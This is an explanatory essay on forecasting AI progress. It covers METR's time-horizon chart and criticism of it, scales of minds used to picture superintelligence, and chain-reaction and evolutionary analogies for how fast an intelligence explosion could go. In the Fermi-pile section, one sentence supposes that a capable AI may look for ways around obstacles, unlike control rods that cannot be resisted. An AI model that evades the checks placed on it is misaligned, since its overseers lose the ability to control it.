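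METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates each point. METR first times skilled professionals as they attempt the tasks. For each task, it takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average. The AI model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%.

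Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula for this curve. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

Here α describes how capable the model is, and β how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β).

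For example, suppose a model has a time horizon of 8 hours and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. Its odds are even on an 8-hour task and 4 to 1 on a 2-hour task, so it succeeds on 80% of 2-hour tasks. It succeeds on 94% of half-hour tasks, and reaches 99% only on tasks that take a person about five minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian point out that these calculations don't use the release dates, so the method doesn't force the points into an exponential trend. In the original data, from 2019 to early 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months. METR found that this exponential trend fitted much better than either a straight line or a curve that goes vertical at a finite date. METR didn't draw an S-shaped curve because the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data would hugely change the predicted ceiling.

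### What people take the chart to mean

The chart has had a large audience. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called it "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". According to Nguyen and Fithian, the chart helped inspire calls to slow AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and US senator Bernie Sanders. These anecdotes don't measure changes in belief, but they suggest that the chart influenced people who were already paying attention to AI.

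In February 2026, Grace Huckins of MIT Technology Review called the chart the most misunderstood graph in AI. Sydney Von Arx, who works at METR, told Huckins that people were reading too much into it (Thompson 2026, *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*). Thompson compares the chart to a meme, which loses precision as it becomes popular.

A time horizon of 8 hours refers to tasks that would take a person 8 hours. People often think it means that a model can work alone for 8 hours, but AI models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than a thousand-hour task, because many people or many copies of a model could share the work.

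People also often mistakenly apply the figure to all jobs. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. When METR looked at other fields, it found similar growth but very different time horizons. In a January 2026 list of the chart's limits, METR estimated that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen than for software. It put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

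The comparison also depends on who does the work. METR's professionals were new to the tasks, so a 2-hour task is better understood as two hours of work for a new employee or freelancer than for someone who knows the project. In November 2026, Hong described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how six models did on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for employees.

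In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus complained that social media posts had extended METR's result on software tasks to tasks in general, which the original paper had not done. News reports generalized in similar ways. Coast FM, for example, reported in *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) that AI was getting twice as good roughly every seven months.

A model with twice the time horizon is not twice as good in any general sense. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues more broadly that test scores can show which model is better, but not how many times better it is. The AI researcher Inioluwa Deborah Raji told MIT Technology Review that a task that takes longer isn't necessarily harder.

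Nguyen and Fithian tested this with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans, instead of assuming a straight line. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both tenfold increases look equally large on a logarithmic axis.

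People also confuse succeeding half the time with being reliable. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who doesn't know which kind of task they have must check the work. According to METR, some tasks are only worth automating if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, and doubling the time horizon doesn't double the amount of work that people can hand over.

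### Criticism of the measurements

In its list of limits, METR also warned that the individual points are imprecise. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) narrowed the uncertainty by adding tasks, but the upper end of the interval was still 2.3 times the central estimate. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. By May 2026, it was warning that results above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

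Witkin considers the chart beyond repair. For the original version, METR had about three successful human attempts per task, many by people its employees knew professionally. It paid participants by the hour, which rewarded slow work, although it also offered bonuses for speed. When METR tried some tasks from its own software projects, the engineers who maintained the software were 5 to 18 times faster than the people it had hired. Witkin also found that about a third of the task families he could identify had published solutions, which AI models might have memorised. On the messier half of the tasks, which were more like real work, no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time.

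A common reply is that these problems move all the points up or down together and leave the growth rate unchanged. Witkin disagrees because unfamiliarity with the work might slow people down more on long tasks than on short ones. That would inflate the recorded times more for long tasks and make progress look faster than it was.

METR answers that its tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even errors that grow with task length wouldn't change the doubling time much. A rough calculation supports this for the long-term trend. A factor of 10,000 is about 13.3 doublings. Suppose the recorded times are correct for the shortest tasks and become steadily more inflated until the longest are 18 times too high, the most extreme ratio in METR's comparison. The true range would be a factor of about 560, or 9.1 doublings, and a measured doubling time of seven months would really be about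 ten, which is noticeably slower but still exponential. The recent trend is more sensitive to such errors because it depends mainly on long tasks, and METR acknowledged that errors in their estimated lengths could make it misjudge the acceleration in 2025.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reached a similar conclusion after including the uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The time horizons themselves were less certain, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, because when a person gives up after five hours, the task may take longer than that. This works against the inflation that Witkin describes. ErnestScribbler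 couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could affect the doubling time.

The growth rate is therefore more reliable than any single data point, at least for software tasks of this kind, but news reports often focus on the latest record.

### The chart in late 2026

The trend has become steeper since 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

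The difference between doubling every seven months and every 3.6 months may sound modest. Starting from 27 hours, it leads to very different results:

| Time from the start | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 6 months | 49 hours | 86 hours |
| 1 year | 89 hours | about 270 hours |
| 2 years | about 290 hours | about 2,700 hours |

After one year, the slower path reaches a little over two 40-hour weeks, and the faster one almost seven. On a linear axis that goes up to 270 hours, both paths start a tenth of the way up and curve upward, with the slower one ending a third of the way up and the faster one at the top. If the chart covers two years, the axis has to reach 2,700 hours. The slower path then ends only about a tenth of the way up and looks almost flat, although it has grown nearly elevenfold.

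On a logarithmic axis, both paths are straight lines from the same point, and the faster one is about twice as steep. In a year it rises by a full power of ten, while the slower one rises about half that distance. The faster line stays about twice as far above the starting point however many years the chart covers. A reader could easily miss that, after two years, it represents more than nine times as many hours.

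The difference looks even smaller when expressed as dates. Growth from 27 hours would reach 167 hours, which METR counts as a working month, around September 2027 on the faster path and June 2028 on the slower one. In the original paper, METR extended the seven-month trend and expected this to happen in 2030.

The trend line has also influenced forecasters. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* extrapolated the long-term trend to a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, then raised the forecast to 24 hours because growth might have sped up. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours early that year, the forecast already seemed too low. November's figure of 27 hours is fairly close to the forecast, but METR measured it on different tasks, so the comparison is only approximate.

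A steeper line on a chart doesn't show why progress has sped up. Time horizons grew about 3-fold a year before 2024 and then about 10-fold a year, a change that *METR time horizons now 10x year* attributed to reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizable share of computing budgets. As of November 2026, METR's figures showed no slowdown. Time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, which is still about 10-fold growth a year. AI systems that speed up AI research could also produce this slope, either alone or combined with reinforcement learning.

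Trend lines can also make one explanation look more certain than it is. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew another METR chart, of the capability of Anthropic's models, in versions with no trend lines, fewer models, or different lines. dprkay thought the points fit both METR's estimate that the pace had doubled and a sudden jump with one new family of models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace.

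The acceleration may be limited to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, which lets developers use reinforcement learning most easily. METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Yet the staff rated newer models "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so judgement was improving too.

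*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extensions of METR's trend with figures from OpenAI and Google about work inside the companies. One extension put the best models' time horizon in September 2026 at 26.7 hours, even at an 80% success rate. Naam calculated that this was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. When Naam compared estimates for the same models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

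Forecasters produced the estimates that Naam criticises by converting a separate index of AI capability into time horizons, so they are not METR's own measurements. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible for any worker, as Naam discusses. Even so, a gap this large is a strong reason not to treat hours on METR's tasks as hours of ordinary research work.

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend on the trend continuing far beyond the tasks METR has tested. METR considers it plausible that time horizons will eventually grow superexponentially, because an AI that could do everything people can do would have no limit on the length of tasks it could complete. But there is little data on how quickly the doubling time would shrink. In one well-known forecasting model, changing only the assumption about this moves the predicted arrival of AI that can automate coding from 2028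 to 2050.

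## What do ladders and scales of minds convey about superintelligence?

METR's chart shows how quickly AI is improving, but not what it would mean for a machine to be far more intelligent than any person. Writers usually try to convey that by arranging familiar minds, such as a mouse, an average person and Einstein, along a line or up a staircase, and putting superintelligence much further on. These pictures also affect what people expect about speed, because AI seems likely to pass humans sooner when they take up less of the scale.

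### Yudkowsky's line

Yudkowsky describes the best-known version in *My Childhood Role Model*. In lectures on the intelligence explosion, he often drew a line from "village idiot" to Einstein, which covers the range of people we meet in daily life. He then drew a much longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end. He put the two humans very close together because their brains have the same parts and differ only in details, while a chimpanzee's brain differs far more from both.

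Scott Alexander's blog post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) works out what this means for timing. If AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, someone who pictures evenly spaced minds would expect it to reach the level of an average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. If minds are instead spaced as on Yudkowsky's line, AI could match the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

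The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be far off to the right. Yudkowsky put the disagreement down to culture. He had learned at twelve about the "Jupiter Brain", an imagined planet-sized computer, and he filled the right side of his line with minds from science fiction. The right end therefore lacks even the limited support from biology that the left end has. Yudkowsky admitted that he was reasoning from fictional evidence, though he thought such stories help people imagine worlds unlike their own.

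### Urban's staircase

On the blog Wait But Why, Tim Urban (2015) put ants, chickens, apes and humans on successive steps of a staircase that continues upward. The steps stand for the quality of thought rather than its speed. Urban argued that a chimpanzee whose brain ran thousands of times faster still couldn't assemble a complicated model with a set of tools. On this staircase, a machine two steps above us would be as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees. Vinding (2020) objected in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that people, unlike chimpanzees, have physics and game theory to help them reason about such a machine.

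Urban suggested that a machine might take years to climb one step from the chimpanzee's level, but only hours per step once it was two steps above humans. Ten steps above us, it might climb four steps every second. If "hours" means one hour, the time per step falls to a quarter of a second over eight steps. Each step then takes, on average, less than a third as long as the one before, whereas in Chalmers's speed explosion the time only halves at each stage.

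In both pictures, AI is at human level only briefly, but for different reasons. Humans are so close together on Yudkowsky's line that AI passes them quickly even at a steady pace. On Urban's staircase, humans occupy a whole step, so AI passes them quickly only if its progress is already accelerating.

### Aschenbrenner's school grades

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared AI models to students at different stages of schooling in a 2024 series of essays. His chart shows effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) on a logarithmic axis, with labels comparing GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler. The rise from preschooler to high schooler took four years, according to the abstract of his talk *Situational Awareness* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2024). He expected an equally large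 jump by 2027. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, explained that readers should then expect models that outperform people with PhDs.

The next chapter of Situational Awareness, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, extends the scale beyond the last school grade. Once AI can do the work of AI researchers, Aschenbrenner expects it to make ten years of algorithmic progress in one year or less. That would be another jump like the one from preschooler to high schooler, starting from AI that already matches expert researchers. He doesn't expect this to happen overnight, because the AI researchers would have to share limited computing power for their experiments.

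The chart holds only if its labels are right and equal multiples of computing power keep producing equal jumps in ability. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, called the comparison of GPT-4 with a bright high schooler a leap of faith. A high schooler can do nearly everything a preschooler can, and will go on to learn more. GPT-4 could pass school exams, but it couldn't find its way around a playground or teach itself how. The school labels make AI progress look like a child growing up, which almost everyone expects to continue on schedule.

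### An image for intelligenceexplosion.com

In August 2011, lukeprog's post *IntelligenceExplosion.com* asked members of the forum LessWrong for comments on a new website introducing the idea of an intelligence explosion. The site's first image was meant to show the process with an arrow from one brain to another. One member who already understood the idea took a while to work out what the image meant. Another suggested using thought bubbles to show people imagining an artificial brain, which then appears and imagines a bigger version of itself. lukeprog instead switched to an image that put AI far beyond Einstein.

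One participant, shokwave, liked the change. In shokwave's experience, people understood the process easily, even from an unclear explanation. The hard part was conveying the end result, an intelligence beyond the far end of the human scale. Shokwave also suspected that people might dispute the process only because they wanted to reject the result. Another participant, steven0461, worried that the image would look like hyperbole unless people first saw the everyday human scale. He also thought the image tied recursive self-improvement too closely to one level of intelligence.

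Shokwave's view rests on personal experience, but the experiments on growth suggest that people may understand that each AI builds a better one and still greatly underestimate how fast the gains add up. Meikle's participants also did not strongly resist the end result. But people can easily agree that a machine will be thousands of times more intelligent than a person without having any idea what that would mean.

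### Distances without a unit

Saying that a machine is some number of times more intelligent than a human has no clear meaning, because intelligence has no agreed unit. Kottke (2015), in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*, quotes Urban's description of a machine "170,000 times more intelligent than a human" and with an IQ of 12,952. These figures don't match, since 12,952 is only about 130 times the average IQ of 100. That ratio doesn't mean much either, because IQ scores show how a person ranks among other people. Each 15 points is one standard deviation, and the highest score among eight billion people would be about 195, so there is nobody to compare with a score of 12,952.

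Even measurable quantities don't settle how far apart minds should be placed on a scale. Alexander considered the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. It is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The gap between mice and chimpanzees is larger than the gap between chimpanzees and humans as a ratio (fivefold versus threefold), but smaller as a difference (2 points versus 5). In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay at Overcoming Bias, one reader proposed the "Sentience Quotient", a logarithmic scale with all humans at about 13 and a maximum of 50. Another replied that it measures information processing, not intelligence.

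Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of the researchers behind *From AGI to ASI*, have a more formal proposal. Their score for a system π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is how well the system does in that environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that produces it, so simple environments count for more. In theory this gives a single scale, but no general method can calculate K, so nobody can use the formula to place a mouse or Einstein on it.

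Without a usable measure of intelligence, whoever draws the picture chooses the spacing between minds. Alexander invented a "Zoological IQ" as an alternative to Yudkowsky's line. On it, a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The table compares it with two other invented scales, one with even steps and one with humans close together. On all three, AI starts at zero and gains 4 points a year.

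| Level reached | Even steps | Humans close together | Zoological IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 10 points, year 2.5 | 10 points, year 2.5 | 10 points, year 2.5 |
| Chimpanzee | 20 points, year 5 | 20 points, year 5 | 20 points, year 5 |
| Village idiot | 30 points, year 7.5 | 100 points, year 25 | 50 points, year 12.5 |
| Einstein | 50 points, year 12.5 | 101 points, year 25.25 | 200 points, year 50 |
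| Time from village idiot to Einstein | 5 years | 3 months | 37.5 years |

The three scales agree completely for the first five years, so progress up to the chimpanzee's level couldn't show which one was right.

Where to put the top of the scale is just as much a choice. Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* has a graph that shows two ceilings on natural intelligence, with humans at the upper one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the gap between a superintelligent machine and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, quotes a critic who asked whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. An elephant has a much bigger brain than a mouse, but that has not given it anything like human power over the world.

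### Uneven abilities

Placing a mind at a single point on a line also assumes that it is about equally good at everything, which current AI is not. *From AGI to ASI* lists a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing, among AI's achievements in 2026. It also mentions that AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. But METR's estimate for making coffee suggested that AI was still far weaker at everyday physical tasks.

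The unevenness also appears within intellectual work. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated the abilities of several AI systems on eight dimensions. Language, factual memory and social understanding were among the strongest. Planning and object permanence (the knowledge that things still exist when they are out of sight) were among the weakest. Children develop these abilities in a different order, and begin to show object permanence in their first year. The ranking compares each system's abilities with one another, so it doesn't mean that AI is worse at object permanence than a baby.

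An AI's strengths and weaknesses can be hard to predict. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) discusses a 2023 experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that looked similar. Today's models are much better than those the consultants used, but *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists other kinds of unevenness that researchers have found. Larger models sometimes do worse than smaller ones on particular tests, and extra reasoning steps can make answers less accurate.

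In another essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky describes a map of possible minds instead of a single scale. Two AI designs on this map might be less alike than a person and a petunia. On Radiolab (2025), the philosopher Stephen Cave discussed the octopus as an image for AI, because octopuses are clever in a very different way from humans. These images convey how strange AI could be, but not how powerful it could become.

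Human level isn't a single point either. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that people differ greatly in ability, education and access to tools, and that there is no agreement on which tasks to count. Shanahan (2012) preferred to describe AI beyond human level in a way that relied less on "a notional scale of intelligence".

Defenders of the ladder can reply that minds may have an order even if nobody can measure the distances between them. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) defines an AI as "supercompetent" if it is better than every human in every productive domain. Suppose the best human scores are 10 in mathematics and 10 in planning. An AI that scores 30 and 12 is above everyone, however much weight each skill gets. An AI that scores 30 and 4 is neither above nor below humanity as a whole, and its place on a single scale depends on the weights. A rough order can also hold between AI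 systems. In the study of eight dimensions, the systems had similar patterns of strengths and weaknesses but differed in overall level, and two Gemini 3 models had the highest overall estimates.

The ladder is therefore easier to defend for a machine far above people than for one in the human range, where AI is better than people at some skills and worse at others. This makes the ladder a poor guide to when an intelligence explosion might start. Aschenbrenner stresses that to start one, AI would need to automate AI research, not every human skill. It could do this while still worse than most people at other things, so steven0461 was right to worry about tying self-improvement to one level.

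### How long AI took to cross the human range

The research group AI Impacts has documented how long AI took to cross the human range, from beginner to expert, at individual tasks. It took about 49 years in chess (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, 2020) and more than 30 years in Go (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020). Other summaries by AI Impacts (2020) cover draughts, the computer game StarCraft and recognizing objects in images.

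| Task | Part of the human range | Time AI took |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner to superhuman | about 49 years |
| Go | beginner to superhuman | more than 30 years |
| Draughts | beginner to superhuman | more than 30 years |
| StarCraft | beginner to high professional | about 20 years |
| Image classification (ImageNet) | untrained to trained human | 3 years |

These times are strong evidence against expecting AI to go from average to genius in a day. They are long partly because they start with beginners. A reader pointed out in a comment on Grace (2015), *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, that a chess champion has both talent and years of training, so the gap between a champion and a beginner doesn't show how much people differ in general intelligence. But the crossing is long even without beginners. Human chess ratings run from about 800 to 2,882, so programs crossing that range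 gained about 42 points a year on average. At that pace, going from a strong club player's 2,000 to the human record would take about 21 years.

AI can cross the last part of the range much faster. By September 2015, no Go program had beaten a professional in a fair game. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one.

Grace doubted that general AI would cross the range much faster than narrow programs, since combining many skills that each improve gradually wouldn't produce a sudden jump. But she also suggested that it might if it worked more like a brain and so gained more from extra hardware. Doubling the hardware added only 30 to 60 rating points to a chess program, while she very roughly estimated that doubling the size of a human brain would add 300.

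Recent progress in mathematics fits the faster expectation better. If Aschenbrenner's comparison of GPT-4 with a high schooler was roughly right for mathematics, AI went from that level in 2023 to proving open research conjectures in 2026. Three years is much closer to the time AI took in image recognition than in chess. AI may take longer in work whose results are harder to check automatically.

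### Millions of copies

Accounts of superintelligence often describe scale by the number of copies instead of a position on a ladder. Aschenbrenner writes of "many millions" of automated AI researchers, perhaps equivalent to 100 million humans, and later of billions of superintelligent systems. Many readers misjudge how far apart such numbers are.

In *Estimating Large Numbers* (2013), Landy, Silbert and Goldin asked adult Americans to mark large numbers on a line. About half placed them in proportion. Nearly all the others put a million about halfway between a thousand and a billion. On a one-metre line from a thousand to a billion, a million belongs about one millimetre from the start, and the halfway point is about 500 million.

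Halfway would be correct on a logarithmic scale, but these participants spaced numbers evenly within each half, so they weren't using one. They seemed to treat "thousand", "million" and "billion" as equally spaced items in a list. According to Nautilus, they were good at comparing 2 million with 800 million, but many treated 980 million and 2 billion as almost the same. Writing out the zeros didn't help. A later study, *Categories of Large Numbers in Line Estimation*, found that the boundaries between number words affected most or all participants, including those who placed numbers accurately.

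The error also influenced judgments about policy in Landy and colleagues' study, where people who spaced the words evenly were more optimistic about political strategies that would achieve very little. The researchers didn't ask about AI, but the same error would distort a forecast of its growth. Someone who hears that a company runs a million copies of an AI and plans to run a billion may feel that the company is halfway there, when it has 0.1% of the planned copies. The growth from a million to a billion may also feel no bigger than the growth from a thousand to a million, although it adds a thousand times as many copies.

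Researchers at Microsoft found that familiar comparisons made it easier for people to remember unfamiliar numbers, estimate new ones and notice errors. *From AGI to ASI* compares the number of AI copies with the world's population. If effective compute keeps growing at its current rate for another decade, then for every copy of an AI that can run today, there could be more copies than there are people on Earth. Time also works well as a comparison. If each researcher counted as one second, the few hundred that Aschenbrenner assumes work at a leading AI company would add up to several minutes, while 100 million would add up to more than three years.

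Knowing the number of AI researchers isn't enough to judge how much they would speed up progress. *Superintelligence 5*, another post from the reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of looking up a fact online. A person who worked ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once would be only a bit faster than one. AI research is easier to divide up, but Aschenbrenner still expects a millionfold increase in research effort to make progress only about ten times faster. A reader who assumed that progress speeds up in proportion to the number of researchers would overestimate the speedup in his forecast by a factor of about 100,000.

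## What do chain reactions, evolution and economic history suggest about speed?

Aschenbrenner's tenfold speedup rests on an estimate of how research effort turns into progress. Most people have no such estimate and instead judge how fast an intelligence explosion would be by comparing it to something that has already happened, such as a nuclear chain reaction, an epidemic, the evolution of the human brain, the industrial revolution or the spread of electricity. These comparisons suggest anything from seconds to decades, and each is a good guide only if whatever set the pace in the older case also sets the pace for AI.

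### Fermi's pile

On 2 December 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team at the University of Chicago started the first human-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses their pile of uranium and graphite bricks to introduce the question of whether AI could take off. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which may escape from the pile or split further atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons that one neutron produces in the next generation.

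If k is below 1, every chain of fissions dies out. The pile still multiplies the few neutrons that uranium gives off by itself, but only by a factor of 1/(1 − k), which is 100 for k = 0.99 and 1,000 for k = 0.999. Fermi's team raised k by pulling out a neutron-absorbing rod a little at a time, and after each pull the neutron count climbed and then levelled off. At 3:25 p.m., Fermi ordered the rod pulled out another twelve inches and predicted that the count would keep climbing. The count doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

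At that point k was only 1.0006. After n generations the number of neutrons has changed by a factor of kⁿ, so doubling takes

ln 2 / ln 1.0006 ≈ 1,155 generations.

With k = 0.9994, the same 1,155 generations would have halved the number instead. An onlooker who had seen the count level off after every earlier pull could easily have expected it to level off again.

How long a doubling takes depends on the generation time as well as k. If 1,155 generations took two minutes, each lasted about a tenth of a second on average, which is slow for a pile. Most neutrons, called prompt neutrons, leave a splitting atom at once, but about 0.6% come later, from the decay of its fragments, and these slowed the whole reaction. Without them k would have been 0.9946, and the reaction would have died out. Yudkowsky points out that if k had been 1.0006 for prompt neutrons alone, the count would have doubled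 every tenth of a second.

| | k | Generation time | Time to double | Time to grow 16,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi's pile | 1.0006 | about 0.1 seconds | 2 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Same k from prompt neutrons alone | 1.0006 | about 0.00009 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 1.4 seconds |

In the AI analogy, an improvement corresponds to a neutron, and k is the number of further improvements it leads to. Yudkowsky describes three cases. If k is below 1, the gains dwindle. If it is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the world economy, and people have some chance to react. If it is well above 1 and improvements quickly lead to more improvements, the AI is "prompt critical". It can rewrite its own software or rent more computers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. Such a factory would be more like a delayed neutron, since it takes years to add to progress.

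A program can improve itself and still have a k far below 1. In 2008 Yudkowsky debated AI takeoff with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. In one of them, Yudkowsky imagines an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, working on its own code. It first becomes 20% faster, then uses the time saved to find further speedups, each round yielding a fifth as much as the last:

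1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + … = 1.25.

However often it repeats the process, it never becomes more than 25% faster than it was at the start.

The pile is a poor model of AI in other respects. Uranium atoms are much alike, so Fermi could calculate k in advance, and he predicted that the pile would become critical between its 56th and 57th layers. AI researchers, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, have to find a new improvement each time, so k could rise or fall along the way, and nobody knows how to calculate it. A capable AI, or the company running it, may also look for ways around an obstacle, whereas the pile could not resist its neutron-absorbing rods. Yudkowsky added in a footnote that he was not arguing by analogy and only wanted to start with a simple process.

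### Generation time and vertical growth

The chain reaction in a pile with a constant k grows exponentially, however fast it is. Many models of an intelligence explosion go further and predict growth that becomes vertical. Ord took the term "generation time" from the study of chain reactions, diseases and populations, and worked out how generation time would have to change for growth to become vertical.

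Suppose that no round of the improvement loop can take less than a day. Then at most 365 rounds fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount of capability, so the total gain over the year is also finite, however large. Growth can therefore become vertical only if infinitely many rounds fit into a limited time, which means that the lengths of the rounds must have a finite sum.

In the speed explosion, the rounds take a finite total time because each takes half as long as the one before. But round times can shrink towards zero and still add up to an unlimited total. Suppose the first round takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 4, and the nth 12/n. A thousand rounds then take about seven and a half years, and a million take about fourteen. The millionth round lasts only half a minute, but the total grows without limit as rounds are added, so the curve never becomes vertical.

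The size of the gains has surprisingly little effect on whether growth becomes vertical, meaning that capability becomes infinite at a finite date. If generation times shrink fast enough, adding the same fixed amount in every generation is sufficient. But if every generation takes a year, even squaring capability each time would not produce vertical growth. Starting from 2, capability would go to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. By the fourth year it would be doubling every month and a half, and the doubling time would keep falling towards zero, but capability would still be finite at every date. A shrinking doubling time therefore shows that growth is superexponential, but not that it will become vertical. For this reason, Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

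Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines takes decades, and designing a better way to train a model takes months. AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes a model capable, and the gains from improving it alone would soon run out. If each round multiplies capability by about the same factor, Ord expects exponential growth at a human pace, then superexponential growth while generation times fall, then exponential growth at a machine pace, and finally a plateau.

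That would still allow extreme speed. If each round took at least a week and raised capability by 10%, capability could grow about 140-fold in a year. The theorem rules out only one shape of growth curve, so people who find infinity absurd can't use it to conclude that progress will be manageable. Ord makes the same point with a simpler case, arguing that many of the dangers would already arise if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve.

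### The early weeks of the pandemic

An epidemic is also a chain reaction, in which k is the number of people each infected person infects. In September 2025 the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser compared reactions to AI with reactions to the coronavirus pandemic in a post on his blog, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He recalled that politicians and journalists kept treating a global pandemic as a remote possibility long after the trend in cases had made its scale foreseeable. He saw the same mistake in talk of an AI bubble. People noticed that AI still made errors when programming and concluded that it would never program well, although a few years earlier AI that could program at all had been science fiction.

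Schrittwieser compared the onlookers in the two cases, and experiments on exponential growth bias give that comparison some support. His evidence that AI would keep improving came from METR's time horizons and GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on tasks from many occupations.

The comparison is a weaker guide to what happens next. In early 2020 epidemiologists knew that cases were growing because infected people infect others within days. They also knew this would continue until people changed their behaviour or too few remained who could catch the disease. AI models' time horizons, by contrast, have grown because companies bought more computing power and found better training methods, and growth could slow if either became harder. AI that speeds up AI research would work more like infection, but people disagree about how strong that effect would be.

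Extending an outbreak's early curve also looks wiser than it is if we consider only the outbreaks that became pandemics. SARS spread quickly at first in 2003 too, but it ended after about 8,000 known cases, so extending its curve for a year would have been badly wrong.

### From chimpanzees to humans

In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky repeatedly drew a different argument from evolution, that a modest change in a mind can bring a large gain in power. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, by his figure, and their ancestors separated only a few million years ago. The human brain is about four times as large, but its overall anatomy is similar. Yet humans came to dominate the planet, and four chimpanzees working together can't do what one human can. Natural selection did not suddenly speed up to produce this difference. If AI development contains a similar threshold, AI capabilities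 could jump while research continues at an ordinary pace.

One of his posts is a dialogue set before any of this happened. A believer predicts that hominids will build on one another's ideas and leave other animals behind. A sceptic replies that chimpanzees have 95% of the same genes, so they should be 95% as good at trading ideas. The sceptic's reasoning is sensible, but hominids did leave other animals behind.

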